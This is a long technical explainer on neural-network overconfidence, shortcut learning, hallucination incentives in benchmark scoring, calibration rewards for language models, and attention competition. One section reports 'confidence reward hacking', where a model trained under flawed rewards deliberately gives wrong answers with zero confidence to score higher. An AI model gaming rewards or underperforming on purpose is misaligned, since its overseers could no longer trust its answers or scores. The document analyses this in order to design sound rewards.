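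Networks also tend to rely on simple features over complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the labels. In one experiment, they placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the label. Swapping the digits at random reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while swapping the vehicles barely changed it. The networks therefore remained confident when the vehicle contradicted the digit.

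In some of Shah and colleagues' artificial data, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex ones 100%, yet the networks still relied on the simple one. Combining several networks did not fix this. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that such extreme results hold beyond their own datasets. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined this bias toward simple features rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

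Gradient starvation is one explanation for why the second feature gets so little weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights according to its remaining error. With two labels and log loss, an example influences the adjustment with strength 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives the correct label.

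In the invented example, every photograph starts with q = 0.5 and an influence of 0.5. Suppose shape is always right but harder to detect, so the model learns the background first. Once it is 99% confident in the background, each matching photograph has an influence of 0.01 and each reversed one 0.99. Averaged over the whole dataset, each kind contributes about 0.01. They push the background weight in opposite directions, so it stops changing. Both still push the model towards using shape, but their combined influence is only 0.02, one twenty-fifth of its starting value. A large network can remove this remaining influence by memorising the reversed photographs one by one.

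*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of this for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models. The proof covers tasks with two labels and two features that affect each other's learning. Making the stronger feature even stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. As a remedy, the paper proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This stops the network from becoming so confident in one feature that it has almost no error left to learn another from.

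The researchers tested this on coloured handwritten digits. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the images in each training subset, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so predictions based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. On blank images that contained only a colour, the ordinary network predicted a label with almost complete confidence, although colour had been wrong in at least 10% of its training images. The researchers chose the settings using the test data, which developers normally cannot do, so the results are probably better than developers could expect in practice.

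### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, have been the standard tests of this problem since Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used them in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made Waterbirds by placing cut-out photographs of birds on new backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. About 95% of the 4,795 training images have a matching background, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model has to classify a celebrity's hair as blond or dark. Blond men appear in 1,387 of its 162,770 training images.

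Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut feature. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. After ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, which is worse than random guessing. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every group, so the networks had fitted the rare images without learning enough from them to classify new ones reliably. These figures do not measure how many of the errors were confident.

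Kirichenko and colleagues found that such networks often learn more about the birds than these results suggest. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on three versions of Waterbirds and tested it on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
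|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen an exception recognised the birds well when the background gave no clue. The problem was mainly that its last layer, which combines the detected features into a score for each label, gave the background too much weight.

These networks had first been trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a simple classifier could recover the harder feature from the network's internal values almost as well as possible. When the digit always matched the label, the classifier could not recover the harder feature as well for cars and trucks. A few exceptions in the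 training data may therefore be enough for a network to learn a harder feature, even if it seldom uses that feature in its answers.

The Waterbirds networks relied on the shortcut even though they had been pretrained on a large general dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, and found that retraining its last layer could reduce its reliance on texture. These results are evidence that a pretrained model can contain the right features and still rely on a shortcut. However, all of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and the problem may be much more or less severe in today's largest models.

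### High confidence far from the training data

Minimising average loss also leaves a model's confidence unconstrained where there are no training examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence can rise arbitrarily close to 100% far from its training data. ReLU networks, which include the usual image networks, are built from linear operations and units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged.

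As almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence in some label approaches 100%. This assumes that no two labels' scores change in exactly the same way throughout a region of the input space, and such a match is very unlikely in a trained network.

The proof has three steps:

1. ReLU units divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input.
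2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. A line from the origin through x therefore crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one.
3. In that last region, the gap between the highest score and any other grows in proportion to α. The network converts score gaps into probabilities with an exponential function, so the highest probability approaches 1.

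With two labels, a score gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4.6 gives 99%, and a gap of 6.9 gives 99.9%. Dividing all scores by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, but here it only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that a different design, which scores an input by its distance from stored points, gives all labels nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from the data.

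The theorem has limited practical relevance because real inputs are usually bounded. Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale a photograph indefinitely. In an experiment with random noise images, Hein and colleagues typically had to multiply the values by 8.1 before a network trained on CIFAR-10 became 99.9% confident, and most images scaled this way were no longer valid. As stated, the theorem also doesn't cover transformers, because their attention calculation is not linear within regions.

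Networks were still overconfident on valid images. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes, and 95% on its own test images. Hein and colleagues reduced the 80% to 26% by also training the network to be unsure about noise images and the variations of them that it classified most confidently. However, its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data. A picture of an indoor dog is even more like the training data, so this training probably would not help with it.

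### Four ways to give rare groups more influence

*Balanced sampling* shows the model each kind of example equally often. Balancing the classes needs only the ordinary labels, but it may leave the shortcut in place. In the invented example, cats and dogs are already equally common, so class balancing changes nothing. In CelebA, about 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond. Giving blond and dark hair equal weight would raise these shares to about 12% and 64%, so gender would still predict hair colour. Balancing all four combinations of gender and hair colour removes this difference, but someone has to record the gender in every training image.

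*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. If group g has n_g examples, the quantity to minimise is

max over g of (1 ÷ n_g) × (sum of the losses in group g)

Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm, group DRO, keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and scales each update to the model by the weight of the example's group. In the background-only example, the best answer is again p = 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.693. Like group balancing, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but it can adapt when one group is harder to learn than another. On MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy there was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with group balancing, and 77.7%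 with group DRO.

*Retraining on misclassified examples* requires no group labels in the training data. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a first model briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data with each of those examples repeated several times. A briefly trained model relies heavily on the shortcut, so its mistakes should include many exceptions. The developer still needs group labels for a small validation set (data held back for choosing settings) to decide how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors.

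*Last-layer retraining* changes only how the model combines the features it has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network on all the data, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. They use held-out examples because reusing the training examples gave worse results. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that reduces its reliance on irrelevant features. They fit it ten times on different balanced subsets and average the results.

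Kirichenko and colleagues compared these methods using their own results and published ones. The balanced-sampling row refers to training on a random subset with groups of equal size.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Group-balanced sampling | Training and validation | – | 89.1% | – | 85.6% |
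| Retraining on errors | Validation | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Training settings also affect the results a great deal. Ordinary training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% on Waterbirds here, but only 60.0% in the first experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, so a difference of one or two points between the remedies means little.

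Last-layer retraining takes little compute and uses group labels only in the validation set. A standard network trained on ImageNet photographs classified 92% of objects correctly against a black background but 86% against randomly chosen backgrounds. Retraining its last layer on images with mixed backgrounds improved both results.

### When the remedies fail

Group DRO can fail when a network is large enough to memorise its training data. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, there is no high-loss group to give more weight. In the first CelebA experiment, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. It reached 86.7% only when Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty on large weights about 1,000 times stronger than usual, which prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Stopping training early worked about as well. Under the same strong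 penalty, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%, because it kept average accuracy high at the rare group's expense.

Small groups remain easy to overfit even with a strong penalty. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this by adding C ÷ √n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant that the developer chooses. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for one of 3,500. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but setting C too high worsened performance on the larger groups. Nguyen (2022) also warns about small groups in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, and instead trains the features and the final classifier on separate parts of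 the data.

Retraining on errors gives extra weight to mislabelled examples as well as rare ones. In another invented case, 9,900 of 10,000 photographs have a matching background, and 200 of those are mislabelled. The other 100 photographs have reversed backgrounds and correct labels. A first model that uses only the background disagrees with the labels of both the 200 and the 100, so all 300 count as errors. If the developer includes each error 20 times, the new dataset contains 4,000 copies of mislabelled photographs and 2,000 copies of reversed ones. The share of matching photographs with wrong labels rises from 2% to 29%, so the second model would learn to be far less sure about ordinary cats and dogs. A good validation set can reveal this damage. Including each error only once is the same as ordinary training.

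The method can also miss the rare examples if the first model overfits the training data, as *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) points out. A model that has memorised the indoor dogs classifies them correctly, so they never enter the list of errors. Deleting hard examples before training would cause a similar loss, as it did when Vysogorets and colleagues pruned CIFAR-100.

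Last-layer retraining can only use features that the network has already learned. It can do little when learning the harder feature didn't reduce the training loss, as with the cars and trucks at a 100% match. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the model may still rely on shortcuts. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced dataset. If there are four groups and the smallest has 20 examples, the developer has only 80 examples for fitting the new layer.

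Balancing is also limited because some groups can be harder to learn than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a preference for simple features can harm some groups even when the data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut. Like undersampling, all of these methods also change the model's probabilities. For the background-only model, correcting those probabilities would bring back the confident errors on indoor dogs.

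The hardest case is a group that nobody has thought of. Sagawa and colleagues' experiments suggest that group DRO still works when the groups are somewhat badly defined, but someone has to suspect the shortcut first. Liu and colleagues found that group labels in the validation set were essential for tuning their method. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that reduces the need for group labels. It retrains the last layer with more weight on held-out examples with high losses, so it doesn't need a balanced dataset. Spectral decoupling also trains without group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, but only after the researchers tuned two settings for each class. A developer who doesn't know that indoor dogs are a problem can't check whether such tuning has improved accuracy on them. The developer would first have to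 find the group with a search for confident errors like the one Lakkaraju and colleagues used.

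## Rewards and scoring rules that favour guessing

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text and produces a base model. Developers then adjust the base model in post-training, often with rewards for good answers, and compare the finished models on benchmarks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces a predictable number of plausible false statements, known as hallucinations, and that the usual ways of scoring answers favour guessing over answering "I don't know". *Nature* published a later version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

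### Facts that pretraining cannot supply

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from everyone else's. To estimate how often a base model lacks such a fact, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

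The reasoning goes back to an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are singletons, meaning that they give a birthday found nowhere else in the data. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data will not include that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source has about the same chance of giving a birthday the model has not seen. The singleton rate therefore estimates how many facts are missing. A model can memorise the singletons, and its errors come from the birthdays it has never seen.

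The training data contain no information about the missing birthdays, so the proof can treat each one as if someone drew it at random after training. Any date the model gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

A base model still gives a date because the text it learned from usually does. If 90% of such passages give a date and 10% say that it is unknown, a base model that fits the text well will give a date about 90% of the time, even for people missing from its data. It may assign the same small probability to every date, which is good calibration, but still write a single date without qualification. A model with calibrated probabilities can therefore make confidently worded errors.

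For N training examples, the theorem gives a lower limit that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate and E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model assigns a probability above 1/E to its own outputs and to real text. If these frequencies differed much, training could reduce the loss by rescaling the probabilities, so δ should be small after pretraining.

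With a singleton rate of 20%, the limit is 18% minus δ for 100 million examples but only 7.7% minus δ for one million, so the theorem is informative mainly for large datasets.

The theorem follows from a more general result about classification. A user can turn any language model into a classifier of true and false statements by accepting only those to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false outputs is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, again allowing for small corrections. For facts without any pattern, the classifier is wrong about half the time, so nearly all the model's statements about them are false.

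### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no false statements, that each fact has one wording, and that every question has a single right answer unrelated to the answers to other questions. They expect more errors if the data contain mistakes or state facts in several ways.

They also assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Filtering can break this assumption. If a filter removes most pages about obscure people, nearly all the remaining facts may be repeated many times, which gives a low singleton rate. Users will still ask about obscure people, so the model will make more errors than expected from that rate.

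Language models can hallucinate even when the question contains all the information they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, counts letters reliably by spelling out the word.

The theorem also does not show that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements if the list is correct. It avoids the limit because it doesn't try to match the distribution of ordinary text, so its δ can be large. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also points out that models can abstain when uncertain. The limit applies to base models, and post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain.

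### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns a higher score on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. The guessing model scores higher, 64 points to 60, even though it gave 36 false answers and the other model gave none.

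Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead graders to score a fair answer containing a hallucination above an admission of doubt. They conclude that extra hallucination tests will achieve little while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They base this on an argument about incentives and did not test whether training models under different scoring rules reduces hallucinations.

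A model can score highly while guessing often. According to a second-hand report on the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, achieved a record 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The site also reported a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. Because the model answered 57% of all questions correctly, this rate is probably the share of the other 43% on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If so, it was wrong on nearly 39% of all questions and abstained on only about 4% or 5%.

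### Charging for wrong answers

A test can remove the incentive to guess by deducting points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points by answering, so it should abstain. The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, evidently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. In the two-model example, a penalty of 3 leaves the abstaining model with 60 points and reduces the guessing model's score to −44.

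Some human exams have long penalised wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want language-model benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. A model could then abstain more often when the threshold was higher, and testers could check whether it did. Without a stated threshold, the model would have to guess how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues recommend adding these rules to established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs.

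The penalty works only if a model's estimate of its chance of being correct is roughly right. The classifier that gives a white dog a 95% chance of being a cat would still answer at a threshold of 0.75. The scoring rule deters doubtful guesses, but not confident errors on unknown unknowns. If developers also use the rule as a training reward, the penalties can lower the model's confidence on such cases, provided the training questions include them.

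### How correctness-only rewards change confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each question, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers usually give a reward of 1 if the answer matches a known solution or passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Unlike the majority-vote rewards in test-time reinforcement learning, these rewards depend on actual correctness, but not on the model's confidence.

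In an invented example, a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. If the model gives A 60% of the time and B the rest, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives A, the average is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

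In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. During training, its mean confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words it produced, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

They also report that positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This metric groups answers into bins by confidence and counts the gap between confidence and accuracy only in bins where confidence is higher. It therefore measures overconfidence across all the answers in those bins, including correct ones, rather than calibration on wrong answers alone.

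The rise in positive calibration error is hard to interpret. Ordinary calibration error, which counts every bin, fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. By the printed formula, positive calibration error is part of ordinary calibration error and cannot exceed it, yet it was 0.362. The researchers must have calculated at least one of the two differently. When they instead asked the model to state its confidence as a number, both measures improved.

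A third measure, AUROC, gives clearer evidence that training made the model's confidence less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. After training, it fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for confidence based on word probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence.

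Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that rewarding a model only for correctness worsened its calibration on questions unlike those in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. In some examples they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the remaining text lacked some or all of the evidence. On questions from this modified dataset, training improved both accuracy and calibration error, though the error remained high at 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed but calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

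### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues add a second term to the reward, which is otherwise 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gives a confidence q between 0 and 1 with its answer, and the second term subtracts the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q².

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

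p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

If a model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.09 when it states a confidence of 0.3, and 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40 when it states a confidence of 1. Under the correctness-only reward, the average is 0.3 in both cases. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is less than the average of 0.09 for an honest attempt.

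The table compares models trained on HotpotQA. All the confidence values are ones the model stated, except in the third row.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model to predict confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
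| Correctness minus squared confidence error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Calibration error on the other datasets was still large, at 0.21, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

The researchers also prompted the model during training to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When they gave the same instruction to the model trained only on correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

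### Rewards that make deliberate failure pay

Small changes to this reward can make it favour deliberately wrong answers. If training rewards only accurate confidence, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.21, even when it states a confidence of 0.3. It can get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

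A model can sometimes score higher by deliberately answering wrong, even when the reward includes correctness. If a developer multiplies the squared-error penalty by k, a model that has a chance p of being right and reports its confidence honestly has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2 and p = 0.3, this is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. Deliberate failure scores higher at k = 2 whenever p is below one half. Tan and colleagues show that the reward is safe from this problem only when k is at most 1. If log loss replaces the squared error, deliberate failure scores higher whenever p is below about 0.65.

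Tan and colleagues derived a general test for such rewards. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward gives no incentive for deliberate failure or dishonest confidence if

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

for every c between 0 and 1, and if a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to 0. The equality comes from setting the derivative of the expected reward, pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), to zero at c = p. For Damani and colleagues' reward, f′(c) = 2(1 − c) and g′(c) = −2c, so both fractions equal −2.

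Their analysis also connects this reward to the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a tester draws the threshold t at random with density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, and counts the model as answering whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. A right answer with confidence c then scores 2c − c² on average, and a wrong one scores −c². These are the rewards that Damani and colleagues use.

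In training experiments on textual and mathematical questions, Tan and colleagues found that models learned to fail selectively under some vulnerable rewards, while safe rewards were resistant to this. Among the safe rewards, those that penalised overstatement less than understatement tended to make models more overconfident. A developer could therefore favour caution by penalising overstatement more heavily where confident errors are especially harmful.

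### The cost to accuracy

A reward can have the right optimum and still be hard to train with. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues and reported lower accuracy than when they rewarded only correctness. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a model trained only for correctness and asked to state its confidence.

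The average loss of accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was much smaller. The model trained with the calibration reward scored 56.5%. The model trained only for correctness scored 60.4% when it only had to solve the problem and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. The loss from the reward itself may therefore be closer to 1 point than 4. The calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.372 to 0.139.

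Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. If more confident answers are more often correct, as they assume, then an update that makes an overconfident model's correct answers more likely also tends to raise its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their method, DCPO, trains the reasoning only on correctness and the confidence number only on calibration. It reached 60.8% average accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128.

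However, DCPO's confidence reward can favour understated confidence. The model generates eight answers to a question, and the target confidence for each is the average of the share of the eight that are correct and that answer's own score, 1 if right or 0 if wrong. The penalty is the absolute distance from the target. Suppose 30% of the answers are correct and the model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The target is then 0.15 for wrong answers and 0.65 for right ones. Since 70% of the answers are wrong, the model minimises its expected penalty by stating 0.15, half its true chance of being correct. With a squared penalty, it would do best by stating the average target, 0.3. Tan and colleagues make the general criticism that this kind of reward does not necessarily favour calibrated confidence. DCPO still did well in tests, which shows that a flawed incentive can work in practice,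 at least with short training runs.

### Stated confidence that barely varies

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, criticise how these methods start training. They sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidence values were below 0.5. The values clustered around a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

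Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model produces. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but states 0.95 on 99% of its attempts and 0.3 on the other 1%. Stating 0.3 earns a higher reward, but by Wang and colleagues' formula, training pushes the model towards 0.3 about 25 times more weakly than if it stated the two values equally often. Gradient starvation has a similar effect on classifiers.

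When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. A model can achieve this by lowering its confidence on every question. If it is right on 60% of questions and always states a confidence of 0.6, its calibration error is zero, yet its confidence does not show which answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues found signs of this on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

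The calibration reward did better in other experiments. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems and measured an average AUROC of 0.753 with the reward, compared with 0.609 for stated confidence before training. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues measured 0.69, compared with 0.54 for their base model. The problem that Wang and colleagues describe therefore does not occur in every training run, and may depend on the prompts or training settings.

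Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the share of correct responses and that response's own result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). About 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, so CalibSFT selects equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state the target confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones. Wang and colleagues report that this improved calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks, with comparable accuracy.

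Preparatory training of this kind can also reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler version, in which their model first learned from 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, this model was better calibrated on other subjects than one trained without the preparation, but less accurate (43.8% compared with 50.9%).

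## How competing text draws a transformer's attention from the evidence

A language model often answers from documents that a user or a search tool has placed in its input, and even a well-trained model can misread them. The evidence is the passage in the input that contains the right answer, and a rival statement is text there that gives a different answer. For example, if a shop's current policy lists a refund time of 14 days and an old email in the same input lists 30, the policy is the evidence and the email is a rival statement. Attention weights partly determine how much each one affects the model's answer.

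### From scores to shares

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. It multiplies that list by three matrices learned in training, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine which tokens match, and the value is the information a token passes on. Just before the model writes its answer, it updates the last token of the input in three steps:

1. Multiply the last token's query by the key of each token, number by number, and add up the products. Dividing by the square root of the list's length gives that token's score.
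2. Raise e to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of all of them. This calculation, called softmax, produces the attention weights.
3. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add up the results.

For a token with score s, the weight is therefore

e^s ÷ (sum of e^score over all tokens)

A transformer has many layers, and each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel with different matrices. Each parallel calculation is an attention head. Some heads, called retrieval heads, copy facts from earlier text. *DySCO* (2026) describes research that found they typically make up less than 5% of all heads.

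In a made-up example, a single attention head gives one evidence token a score of 5 and each of 1,000 neutral tokens a score of −5. Softmax uses the exponential of each score, so the evidence contributes e⁵, or about 148.4, and the neutral tokens together contribute 1,000 × e⁻⁵, or about 6.7. The evidence therefore gets 148.4 ÷ 155.1, or about 96%, of the attention weight. The table shows what happens when the input changes.

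| Input | Evidence | Rival statements | Neutral tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and 1,000 neutral tokens | 96% | – | 4% |
| The same, plus one rival scoring 5 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| The same, plus three rivals scoring 5 | 25% | 74% | 1% |
| Evidence and 23,000 neutral tokens | 49% | – | 51% |
| One rival and 1,000 neutral tokens, no evidence | – | 96% | 4% |

Attention weights grow exponentially with attention scores, so a rival statement that scores 10 points higher than a neutral token receives e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight. Adding that statement therefore takes as much weight from the evidence as adding about 22,000 neutral tokens.

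Attention weights are shares, not measures of truth or confidence. In the last row, a false statement gets 96% of the weight because nothing else in the input matches the question. A weight of 49% also doesn't mean the model is 49% confident. Later layers turn the mixture of values into probabilities for the next word and may give one of two equally weighted answers a probability of 95%.

### An experiment that holds length fixed

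Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether real models behave like this example. Each input hid one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu compared the probability that a model gave to the right code under four conditions:

- The evidence appears alone with the question.
- Neutral text surrounds it, made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
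- Competing statements surround it. They use the same wording to give codes for nouns drawn from a list of 51, so some of them give the river a different code.
- Masked filler surrounds it. The model cannot attend to this text, but the text still counts towards the distance between the evidence and the question.

In the last three conditions, the text was the same length and the evidence was in the same position. With neutral text, accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 on four of the five models at up to 4,000 tokens. One of those four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed in that range up to 32,000 tokens. The fifth model scored 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens. With competing statements, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

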